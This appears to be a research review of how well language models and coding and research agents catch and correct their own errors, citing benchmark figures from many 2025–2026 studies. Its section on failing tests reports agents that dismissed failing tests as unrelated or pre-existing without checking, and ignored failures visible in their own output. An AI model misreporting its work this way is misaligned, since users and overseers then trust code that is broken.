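The 85% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few kinds of failure were very common. If each failed retry had drawn its fault at random from the same mix, 75% would still have matched, so the excess is about 11 points. Still, most of the replacement questions failed too, even though the models had already learned which questions were faulty, the step that Huang and colleagues thought was holding models back.

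*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also found that detecting more errors did not mean correcting more of them, though it tested older models. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%. A Claude model flagged only 10.1% but corrected 29.1% when asked to revise, so it fixed many errors it had not flagged. Giving the models their own guesses about where the error was lowered their correction rates, with GPT-3.5's falling to 15.5%.

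### Newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested more recent models and found that the task matters a great deal. One of their tasks was SAT, in which the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. As with a Sudoku, a solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. They also used BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The correction and spoiling rates below follow from the four outcomes they report:

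| | Accuracy before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (multiple choice) | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

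Re-checking improved the model's answers on SAT problems. Huang and colleagues had asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer in the first place. One reason, seen on SAT, is that a model can be good at testing answers even when it is bad at finding them. The model can test its answer without outside information because the question includes the formula. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare the review with a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

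Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gained 2.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam even though it abandoned more than three-quarters of its initially right answers. That is roughly what you'd expect if most of those answers had been guesses and the review produced new guesses.

For some questions, the model has nothing to check its answer against. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested Chain-of-Verification, in which a model answers its own checking questions from memory, on questions about molecules and crystals. For formation energy, a measured property of a material, the error rate was 29.5% with the method and 31.3% without it, which the study reports as no improvement.

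Gains from re-checking can also depend almost entirely on how low the model's initial accuracy is. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solve Math500 problems and then try again with a cue to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers and changed 22.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, re-checking raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 50%.

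*REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft and to withhold answers it can't support. It corrected a smaller share of errors, 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%), but spoiled only 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). At those rates, re-checking corrects more answers than it spoils as long as draft accuracy is below the break-even point of about 92%.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also studied cases where a model changes course unprompted ("wait, let's re-evaluate"), which people sometimes take as a sign of insight. These changes appeared in about 6% of solutions, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. A model may be more likely to change course when its solution is already going wrong, which would explain part of this. But when the researchers compared solutions to the same maths problem, those with a change of course were still about 8 points less accurate.

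Two other recent papers report results similar to those of Kang and colleagues. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that 85% to 95% of re-checks during reasoning only confirmed an earlier result, though many of those results may have been right. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

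### Corrections that only repair the format

A benchmark's grading program can only mark an answer it finds in the model's text, so it marks a response wrong if the model runs out of tokens before stating an answer. If the model then states the answer during its review, the result looks like a correction, although the model did not replace one answer with another.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer. In 12 combinations of model and task where the program often couldn't read the first answer, they found that formatting affected accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves did. They also ran a smaller experiment, with five combinations, on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Review appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but the net gain was zero in all five combinations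 when they counted only questions where the program could read both answers.

Formatting can also make a review look harmful if the first answer is readable and the revised one isn't. Chen and colleagues measured a loss with prompts that often caused the model to run out of space during the review, and a gain on the same tasks with repaired prompts. Real changes of answer contributed little to either result.

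The same problem appears in other studies. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer turned only five failed answers into passing ones, all by fixing their formatting. In the chemistry study, about a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers on formation energy used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread. This made the method look worse than it was until the researchers accounted for it.

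Formatting may also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain on GSM8K in Zhang's results. The model initially scored 17.4%, while Command R7B, a model of similar size, scored 88.0% on the same benchmark in Silver and colleagues' tests. Because Llama started so low, some of its corrections may be answers it could have given the first time with a better prompt or more room to work through the problem.

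## How many of their own errors do coding agents catch by testing?

A coding agent can run its program and see what happens, so it can nearly always get new evidence about its answer, unlike a model that only re-reads its own reasoning. Running the program helps a lot with errors that make it crash or print something obviously wrong. It helps much less when the agent has misunderstood what the program should do, because the agent then writes its tests with the same misunderstanding.

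### What happens at the first check

Luo and colleagues published a diagnosis of command-line agents in September 2026. They ran ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. Three language models located the first candidate answer in each attempt, and the researchers graded that answer using the replay described earlier. The same three models read the output of the agent's first round of checks and labelled whether it exposed an error. The researchers then compared the candidate's grade with that label and with the final answer's grade.

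| | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong candidates flagged (detection rate) | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Flagged candidates that were wrong | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Passed candidates that were right (pass reliability) | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors repaired (repair rate) | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from first candidate to final answer | 25.4 points | 14.6–36.5 points |

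The agents checked almost all of their solutions, although their basic prompt never told them to test a finished one. When a check flagged an error, it was nearly always right. On average, 68% of the first candidates were wrong, so even flags raised at random would have been right 68% of the time, which makes this result a little less impressive.

The detection rate of 61.4% is generous, partly because a program counts as a candidate as soon as it is complete, even if the agent has never run it. In the Coq example, the candidate was a proof that the agent had not yet compiled, though most programmers would consider the first compile part of writing the proof. Errors that show up the first time a program runs are the easiest to catch, so the detection rate is probably lower for work that an agent has already debugged.

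The other rule counts an error as detected if a command's output visibly contradicts the task, even when the agent doesn't notice. Some errors the agent missed may therefore be counted as failed repairs, so the 49.4% doesn't separate agents that tried and failed to fix an error from agents that never noticed it.

### What the 25-point rise includes

Average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first candidate to 57.3% at the end. This rise includes the effects of everything the agent did after the first candidate, such as debugging, rewriting and later rounds of tests, so it can't all be credited to the first check. The language models labelled only the first round.

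For each model, multiplying the share of wrong candidates by the detection rate and the repair rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement in accuracy came from errors that the first check exposed and the agent then fixed. Averaged over the ten models, this is about 18.5 of the 25.4 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it is only about 20 of 36.5 points, so much of its improvement seems to have come from errors that its first check missed. The estimates can't be exact because the starting accuracy covers only attempts that the researchers could replay, while the final accuracy covers all attempts.

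The rise also depends on where the three language models placed the candidate. If they placed it too early, they counted unfinished work as a wrong answer and finishing it as a correction. All three chose the same location in 74% of attempts, and voting settled most of the rest. On 20 attempts that people had checked by hand, each model was right 77% to 87% of the time about whether there was a candidate, whether the agent checked it and what the check found. The labels are accurate enough to support the broad pattern, but not differences of a few points between models.

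The broad pattern has an odd feature. The models with the best final results caught a smaller share of their errors:

| | First candidate right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
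| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Stronger models probably make fewer mistakes that crash a program, so their remaining errors are harder to see. This would match the earlier finding that, on maths problems, better models make fewer slips and more errors of understanding.

Luo and colleagues instead emphasise that the repair rate and final accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. They take this as a sign of how much recovery matters, and it helped motivate their attempt to train weaker models on a stronger model's checks and repairs. But the two are correlated partly because every repaired error counts as a solved task, and a capable model will tend to do well on both. The accuracy of the first candidate, before any repair, also has a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. The detection rate has a correlation of −0.92 with final accuracy, but that doesn't mean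 catching errors makes an agent worse.

### How a test inherits a misreading

Suppose a shop asks an agent for a function that takes 10% off orders over £100. An order of exactly £100 should get no discount. The agent writes the function and then a test for this borderline case, and three things can go wrong:

| | Code charges | Test expects | Agent's own test | Code is really |
|---|---|---|---|---|
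| Slip in the code | £90 | £100 | Fails | Wrong |
| Misreading in both code and test | £90 | £90 | Passes | Wrong |
| Misreading in the test only | £100 | £90 | Fails | Right |

The test catches the error if the agent understood the task but typed the wrong comparison sign. But if the agent misread the shop's "over £100" as "£100 or more", it wrote that reading into both the code and the test, so the test passes. Adding tests for £99 and £101 or rerunning the same test won't help, because running a test gives the agent new evidence about what its code does, not about what the shop wanted.

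A test can also be wrong when the code is right. The agent then has to decide which to change, and if it trusts the test, it will break working code.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often self-written tests reject correct code and how often they pass wrong code. In results from November 2026, they had four models write test suites from a written specification, without seeing any code. They ran each suite on the correct version written by the project's human developers and on wrong versions written by the same model.

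| | Suites that reject correct human code | Suites that reject wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 84% |

A useful test suite rejects wrong code much more often than correct code, and only GLM-5.2's suites clearly did so. The figures for wrong code are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model, while the figures for correct code are less uncertain. Between 11% and 24% of the suites didn't run, and these may have been counted as rejections. Even if they all were, only 40% to 63% of the suites that ran accepted the correct code.

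*REAgent* (2026) reports an even lower figure under a stricter standard. It counts a test as correct only if the test reproduces the reported bug and passes once the official fix is in place. The accompanying tests of existing behaviour must also pass both before and after the fix. When models wrote tests directly, 13% were correct. The paper's own method, which adds guidance and several rounds of revision, raised this to between 23% and 46%. The paper also argues that imperfect tests can still help an agent solve more tasks.

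These error rates are much higher than the false-alarm rate among command-line agents, where about 90% of correct candidates passed their first check. One likely reason is that a working agent can see its code when it writes its tests. If a test and the code disagree, the agent can change the test, which removes false alarms but makes the test more likely to share the code's mistakes.

Cuadron and Gupta traced a similar case step by step in a real project, where GPT-5.6 was extending cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. One request was for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer can write above a function to turn it into a command. The agent made each of them work on its own. The next request, in a new conversation, was to make the decorators work together on one function. The agent looked through the project's history, saw that the decorators were new and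 wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that two of the three no longer did anything on their own.

The agent then tested the labels in combination, saw all 41 tests for that part of the library pass, and submitted. Two hidden tests from the previous request failed. The agent had decided the old behaviour didn't matter, so it neither kept that behaviour nor tested for it. Claude Opus 5.5 and four other models got the same request right on their first attempt. Cuadron and Gupta picked this case for its clarity, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often.

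### What a pass is worth at the end of the work

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on features that grow over several requests. It uses 73 features from the histories of real software projects, each split into 2 to 10 stages that an agent builds in order in a single session. Hidden tests grade each stage, but the agent never learns the result and continues from whatever code it has. The researchers tested ten agents in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

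In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agent ran had passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Across all stages the figure was 50.4%, so knowing that the agent's own tests passed adds very little:

| | All stages that pass the hidden tests | Stages that pass the hidden tests, given that the agent's own tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 50.4% | 52.7% |
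| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The fall from 71.3% to 24.5% happens mainly because the agent is building on broken code and its tests rarely reveal this, rather than because it writes worse tests after a failure. Among all stages that followed a failure, whatever the agent's own tests had shown, only 22.6% passed the hidden tests. The agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of these stages. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them.

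In the odds form used earlier, a pass here multiplies the odds that the code is right by about 1.1, where 1 would mean a pass gives no evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent on the benchmark, 68.6% of stages were right when its last test passed and 68.1% when its last test failed.

A much larger study of easier requests found a similar result. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models sequences of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects, and examined 55,487 submissions. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Their figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run.

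These figures can't show that agents gain nothing from testing, because they describe only the last test before the agent stops. By then, the agent has already fixed many of the errors its tests could find. Suppose an agent starts with ten errors, finds six by testing and fixes them all. Its tests now pass, but four errors remain that the final pass doesn't reveal. A first check can therefore expose three-fifths of wrong answers even though a final pass gives a user almost no information about whether the answer is right.

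Agents seem to benefit somewhat from testing more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues had three language models judge whether an agent's checks covered everything the specification asked for. Agents passed the hidden tests on 54.9% of stages with full coverage and 42.1% of stages with partial coverage. The gap was still about 12 points when the researchers compared agents on the same stage, though agents that test thoroughly may also write better code.

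In 239 stages that did not immediately follow a failure, the agent wrote incorrect code even though its checks covered every requirement and its last test passed. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or unfinished work caused 24.3%. To see whether the hidden tests were unfair, one of the researchers looked up the first failed expectation in 60 sampled stages. The specification stated the expectation outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14, so the agent could have worked out the right behaviour in all 60.

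Hidden tests can, however, fail code that meets the specification. In Cuadron and Gupta's sequences, a model that re-ran disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests to the benchmark's tests, usually because a test was stricter than the specification. Some of the errors that agents seemed to miss on that benchmark may therefore have been faults in the tests.

Agents also miss errors by testing only what they have just built. In 38.5% of the first failures in Cuadron and Gupta's sequences of requests, the new behaviour passed all its hidden tests and only older behaviour broke, which the agent had usually built itself. Wang and colleagues found this to be much rarer. Among their runs whose new feature worked at the end, only 3.3% had broken something that existed before. The two studies counted it differently, but the set-up may matter too. Wang and colleagues' agents kept one conversation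 throughout, while Cuadron and Gupta's started each request in a new conversation, with no memory of what they had built before.

### Failing tests that agents explain away

An agent can also find an error and dismiss it. In 367 of the stages that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent stopped work after its last test failed. In 321 of these, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its change or existed before it.

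A failing test is sometimes unrelated to the agent's change. Large projects often contain tests that fail because of a missing network connection or an outdated library, and 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. Agents could check by running the same test on the code as it was before the change. If it failed there too, the change didn't cause the failure. They did this in only 23 of the 321 cases.

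Checking whether a failure existed before the latest change can mislead an agent that is building on its own work. The earlier code includes everything the agent wrote in previous stages, so a failure that was already there may still be the agent's own mistake. To find out whether it caused the failure, the agent has to test the code from before its first stage.

Cuadron and Gupta found more direct evidence that agents ignore correct warnings. They sampled 300 submissions that had failed the hidden tests, drawn from five models. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading, and that test was failing when it last appeared in the output. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of their results. A better test would not have helped in these cases, because the agent already had the evidence it needed.

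### Do agents that write more tests solve more tasks?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from the December 2025 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified on the benchmark's 500 tasks. All six used the same simple software, which recommends testing edge cases but does not require it.

| | Attempts in which the agent wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
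|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but came within three points of the top score. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tests are useless. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions and reran four of the models on the same tasks.

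The researchers told GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file, and it began doing so on 93% of the tasks. It solved 359 tasks both before and after the instruction was added, but they weren't all the same tasks. It solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. The researchers ran each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs could explain these changes. Gemini 3 Pro, which received similar instructions, solved five fewer tasks than before.

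When told not to write any test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer, while reading 49% and 33% fewer tokens. None of the four differences is statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a real loss. For Kimi, the plausible range is from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better.

Another limitation is that Chen and colleagues varied how agents checked their work, not whether they checked it. An agent that writes no new test file can still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code directly. Their result therefore doesn't show that coding agents can skip testing.

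The contents of the agents' test files help explain why the files made so little difference. An assertion states what a result should be and fails if the result differs, while a print statement only displays the result for the agent to read. All five models that wrote enough files to compare used more print statements than assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and five assertions. Much of this testing only showed the agent what the program did, and the agent still had to judge whether the output was right.

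Between 52% and 60% of the assertions the agents wrote checked for one exact value. These tests most easily repeat an agent's misreading of the task, because the agent has to decide the exact answer beforehand. They can also reject correct code that works slightly differently, which may be one reason so many self-written suites reject the developers' own versions of the code.

### What happens when someone else reports the error

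If agents miss errors because their tests rest on the same assumptions as their code, outside feedback should help even if it contains little information. When an agent's work on a request failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work.

The ten models repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request without the message, and 28% to 60% with it. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help, so the gain came from learning that something was wrong. With the message, the share of 20-request sequences that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59% on average. Agents can therefore fix many of the errors they miss.

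Telling a coding agent which tests failed helps more than telling it only that its code is wrong. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one rejection that gave no details, and 54% to 59% after up to eight. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rejections without details.

The researchers also rejected correct work at random to measure the effect of false alarms. With GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the code still worked after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. So *b*, the chance that a false alarm spoils a right answer, was about 2%, far below the 50% in the running example. When *b* is that low, a check can raise many false alarms and still do more good than harm, even for an agent that is usually right.

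That figure may not apply to false alarms from an agent's own tests. An agent told only that its code was rejected has no wrong result to aim for, so it can look through the code, find nothing to fix and leave it alone. But if a mistaken test expects £90 for a £100 order, the agent could break a working function by changing it to return £90.

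## Do further searches help a research agent correct its answer?

Once a research agent has a candidate answer, its main source of new evidence is another search, because it has no compiler or test suite to run. But extra searching can raise accuracy even if the agent never checks its answer, since a second attempt at a hard question sometimes succeeds after the first fails. Running the agent several times and picking one of its answers can also raise accuracy. To attribute a gain to checking, researchers have to compare an agent that checks its answers with one that makes as many attempts without checking.

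### Telling the agent to keep searching

Zeng and colleagues tested open-weight models from 2025 on a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. They first raised the limit on searches, but this had little effect because the agents were stopping well before they reached it. Qwen3-2507 hardly searched more when its limit rose from 15 calls to 50, and its accuracy sometimes fell.

The researchers then offered the agents more searches after they had answered. With 50 more calls available, GLM-4.5 more than doubled its tool use, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds of 15 calls each. The gains shrank as the rounds went on, and too many rounds lowered accuracy. Zeng and colleagues suspect that models struggle to reason coherently over such long trajectories.

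GLM-4.5 started with 81 wrong answers in 100, so a gain of eight means that it fixed a net tenth of its errors. The gain probably didn't come from checking, because the message that offered more searches invited the agent to look for another solution and didn't ask it to test its answer. The extra round was closer to a second attempt, with the first still visible to the agent. Further attempts help a lot on BrowseComp, where an agent often fails because it followed the wrong line of search. In a separate experiment, GLM-4.5 answered 16% of the questions correctly in a single attempt, but over 32 independent attempts it found the right answer at least once for 67% of them.

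### Checking each answer in a separate run

Someone who runs an agent 32 times still has to choose one of its answers. The simplest way is to take the most common one. Zeng and colleagues compared this with using their verifier, which looks for evidence on each condition in the question. They started from eight attempts by GLM-4.5 and spent extra tool calls either on more attempts or on verifying the answers they already had:

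| GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp | Accuracy | Tool calls beyond the first eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16% | – |
| Majority vote over 8 attempts | 35.7% | 0 |
| Majority vote over 32 attempts | 40.8% | about 560 |
| Vote over 8 attempts, weighted by the verifier's scores | 45% | about 100 |

The weighted vote scores 29 points higher than a single attempt. About 20 of those points came from voting over eight attempts without any checking, and the verifier added the other nine. The weighted vote beat 32 attempts by only about four points, but it used less than a fifth as many extra calls.

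Zeng and colleagues explain this by the difference between solving and checking. On average, GLM-4.5 made 75.3 tool calls to find a candidate answer on BrowseComp and 18.0 to check one. Those averages can't describe the attempts in the table, because each was limited to 50 calls. The 24 extra attempts in the table used 560 calls, or about 23 each, and checking eight answers used 100, or about 12 each. A check therefore took about half as many calls as an attempt, not the quarter that the averages suggest. The verifier did better mainly because eight checks helped more than 24 further votes in identifying the right answer.

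Voting works badly when few attempts reach the right answer. Another model, K2, found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on about 34% of the questions, but a majority vote over those attempts was right on only about 12%. Verifying eight answers took about 77 calls and raised K2's accuracy from around 10% to 18%, while 24 more attempts took about 370 calls and raised it to 15.2%.

Averaging the scores from four verification runs per answer also raised K2's accuracy on the Chinese version of BrowseComp from 31% to 36%. Averaging would have changed nothing if the verifier had made the same mistakes each time, so at least some of its errors were random.

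The advantage of checking shrinks on easier questions. On the text-only part of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, K2 needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it. On xbench-DeepSearch, a set of Chinese search questions, adding a verifier to GLM-4.5's eight attempts raised accuracy only from 67.6% to 68.0%.

An agent that searches well may still be poor at checking answers. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long searches, answered 43% of the BrowseComp sample correctly, more than twice GLM-4.5's share. But it did poorly as a verifier, so Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 verify its answers. With 16 attempts and GLM-4.5's checks, accuracy reached 69%. Because a different model did the checking, this result isn't evidence that Tongyi DeepResearch can correct itself.

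### Checking one condition at a time

The verifier in these experiments lists the conditions, searches for evidence and works out a score in a single run. If it lists the conditions differently for two candidates, their scores aren't comparable. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, fix the list in advance and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model splits the question into separate conditions that a right answer must meet. It does this once.
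2. The agent attempts the question and produces a candidate answer.
3. The model searches for evidence on each condition and marks it as supported, not found or contradicted.
4. The program gives the candidate one point for each supported condition and none for the others, then takes the average. A candidate with *k* supported conditions out of *m* scores *k*/*m*.
5. If the score is 1, the program returns the candidate and stops. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and the program returns the candidate with the highest score.

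This process selects among answers rather than revising them. The agent is never told why a candidate failed, and it starts its next attempt from the question alone. The program stores each verdict, so it checks a repeated answer only once.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure with two models on 564 questions from four benchmarks. They allowed up to four attempts per question and compared several ways of choosing an answer from the same four attempts. The last row below, derived from their figures, shows how often at least one of the four was right, which is the upper limit for any selection method.

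| | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues' verifier | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Model reads all four solutions and writes a final answer | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |
| At least one of four attempts right | 74% | 82% |

FineVerify gained 8.2 points over a single attempt with GPT-5-mini and 5.6 with Gemini-3-flash, but most of this gain is available without new searches. When the agent stated its confidence with each answer, choosing its most confident answer gained 6.6 points with GPT-5-mini. FineVerify added another 1.6 points, or nine questions out of 564. With Gemini-3-flash, FineVerify got eight more questions right than choosing by stated confidence, and one more than the method that combines all four solutions.

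The whole-answer verifier did slightly worse than stated confidence for both models, even though it searched for evidence on every candidate. The 95% confidence intervals that Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-5-mini overlap heavily on every benchmark. Still, the results don't support the idea that searching again necessarily gives a better estimate of whether an answer is right than the confidence the agent stated when it answered.

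The advantage of checking conditions separately seems to grow with the number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 16 attempts by GPT-5-mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of documents. FineVerify's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed nearly flat and that of choosing by stated confidence levelled off. Careful checking may matter more with more candidates because there are more plausible wrong answers to reject.

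With only four attempts per question on BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all the errors remaining after verification were on questions where the agent never found the right answer. GPT-5-mini found it at least once for 122 of the 200 questions, and FineVerify chose a right answer for 121 of those. The other 78 questions had no right answer among the attempts, so a perfect verifier would have gained only one more question.

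Four attempts by GPT-5-mini without a verifier cost an average of $0.41 per question, compared with $0.11 for a single attempt. FineVerify cost only slightly more than the four attempts, at $0.45, partly because it could stop as soon as one candidate met every condition.

### What to do when a search finds nothing

Zhao and colleagues also tested a more lenient version of the program. When they counted "not found" as a pass, so that only a contradicted condition lowered the score, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% it scored with a single attempt. Giving half a point for "not found" worked about as well as giving none.

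A hand-checked sample of five right and five wrong answers per model helps to explain the fall. It shows how the models marked the individual conditions:

| | Supported | Not found | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, right answers | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, wrong answers | 43.3% | 51.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini-3-flash, right answers | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-flash, wrong answers | 80.7% | 15.7% | 3.6% |

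Searches contradicted few conditions outright, even for wrong answers (three of 60 with GPT-5-mini and three of 83 with Gemini-3-flash). When a wrong answer failed a condition, it was usually because the search found nothing to confirm that the answer met it. Web pages seldom list what a person or company didn't do, so if a wrong candidate never won a certain prize, there may be no page recording that.

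When "not found" counts as a pass, most wrong answers get a perfect or near-perfect score. The program keeps the earliest candidate in a tie, so it often returns the agent's first answer, and accuracy falls back towards that of a single attempt.

The sample also shows how easily a partial check can mislead. Gemini-3-flash's wrong answers met about four-fifths of their conditions. If an agent looked up three at random, it would find support for all three roughly half the time, and more often if it favored the clues that had led it to the answer.

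A strict rule can count against a correct answer, because a search can fail to confirm something true. One question was which of the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per person in 2023 ranked as most equal on a European gender index. The agent correctly answered Finland. But the OECD's web page showed figures for 2022 until the reader changed the year, and the verifier could read only the page as it first loaded, so it marked the mammography condition as not found.

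Problems like this may be one reason FineVerify did worse on the open web. When at least one of GPT-5-mini's four answers was right, FineVerify chose a right one 99.2% of the time on the fixed documents of BrowseComp-Plus, but 89.0% of the time on DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that uses live web search.

Zhao and colleagues used FineVerify's records to find ten faulty questions among the 200. In one, the official answer failed two of the question's conditions, a mosque's floor area and the age of a nearby hospital. They corrected the ten questions before measuring accuracy, which might have favoured their own method, so they also tested 150 other questions without correcting them. On those, FineVerify raised accuracy from 53.3% with one attempt to 64.0%, compared with 62.7% for stated confidence.

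### Sending the verdict back to the agent

Choosing among several attempts doesn't solve a question if every attempt is wrong. The agent can instead use a check to learn what went wrong and then try again. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built DeepVerifier to provide such checks. They tested it mainly with an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

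Two annotators first compared failed trajectories with human solutions and recorded 555 errors, which they grouped into 13 types. The most common errors were in finding sources, such as relying on the wrong evidence or searching too generally. Reasoning errors, such as drawing a conclusion too early, were the next most common.

DeepVerifier uses this catalogue to decide what to check. It first summarises the trajectory, listing each source and what the agent took from it. It then matches suspicious steps to types of mistake and writes up to three yes/no questions, each tied to a source, that could confirm or refute the riskiest claims. A search agent answers the questions, and a judge scores the candidate answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the original agent receives up to three instructions and tries again. This repeats until the judge accepts an answer or the agent reaches the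 retry limit.

Wan and colleagues compared this check with two simpler ones on 90 answers to GAIA questions that require web browsing. The rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report, which imply that 42 of the 90 answers were wrong.

| | Wrong answers flagged (detection rate) | Right answers flagged (false-alarm rate) | Passed answers that were right (pass reliability) |
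|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that does no new searches | 14% | 0% | 57% |
| Search agent that checks the answer as a whole | 48% | 6% | 67% |
| DeepVerifier | 71% | 21% | 76% |

New evidence made a large difference. The judge that did no searches caught obvious failures but missed six of seven wrong answers. The agent that checked the whole answer could search, but it tended to redo the entire task and make the same mistakes. Asking a few narrow questions raised the detection rate by almost half, but also raised false alarms from three to ten.

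Those false alarms matter more here than in selection because the agent acts on them. When DeepVerifier rejects an answer, the prompt for writing the instructions describes the answer as wrong, without qualification. If the answer was right, the agent still gets detailed instructions for replacing it.

Accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then slipped back:

| Rounds of feedback | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
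|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 52% | 56% | 60% | 59% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 41% | 47% | 45% | 44% |
| BrowseComp | 5% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

Wan and colleagues found that the agent's changes at first corrected more answers than they made wrong. Corrections soon became rare, but the agent still changed a few right answers to wrong ones in later rounds. On xbench-DeepSearch, accuracy fell from 47% to 41% between the second and third rounds, so at least six right answers per hundred questions must have turned wrong in that round. The verifier must have rejected those right answers first, because the loop stops once it accepts an answer.

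The break-even formula suggests that this check would raise accuracy for any agent that starts below about 77%, assuming the agent corrects flagged errors at the same rate as it replaces doubted right answers with wrong ones. The true limit is probably lower, because abandoning a right answer is easier than finding one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started at 52%, low enough for an imperfect check to help.

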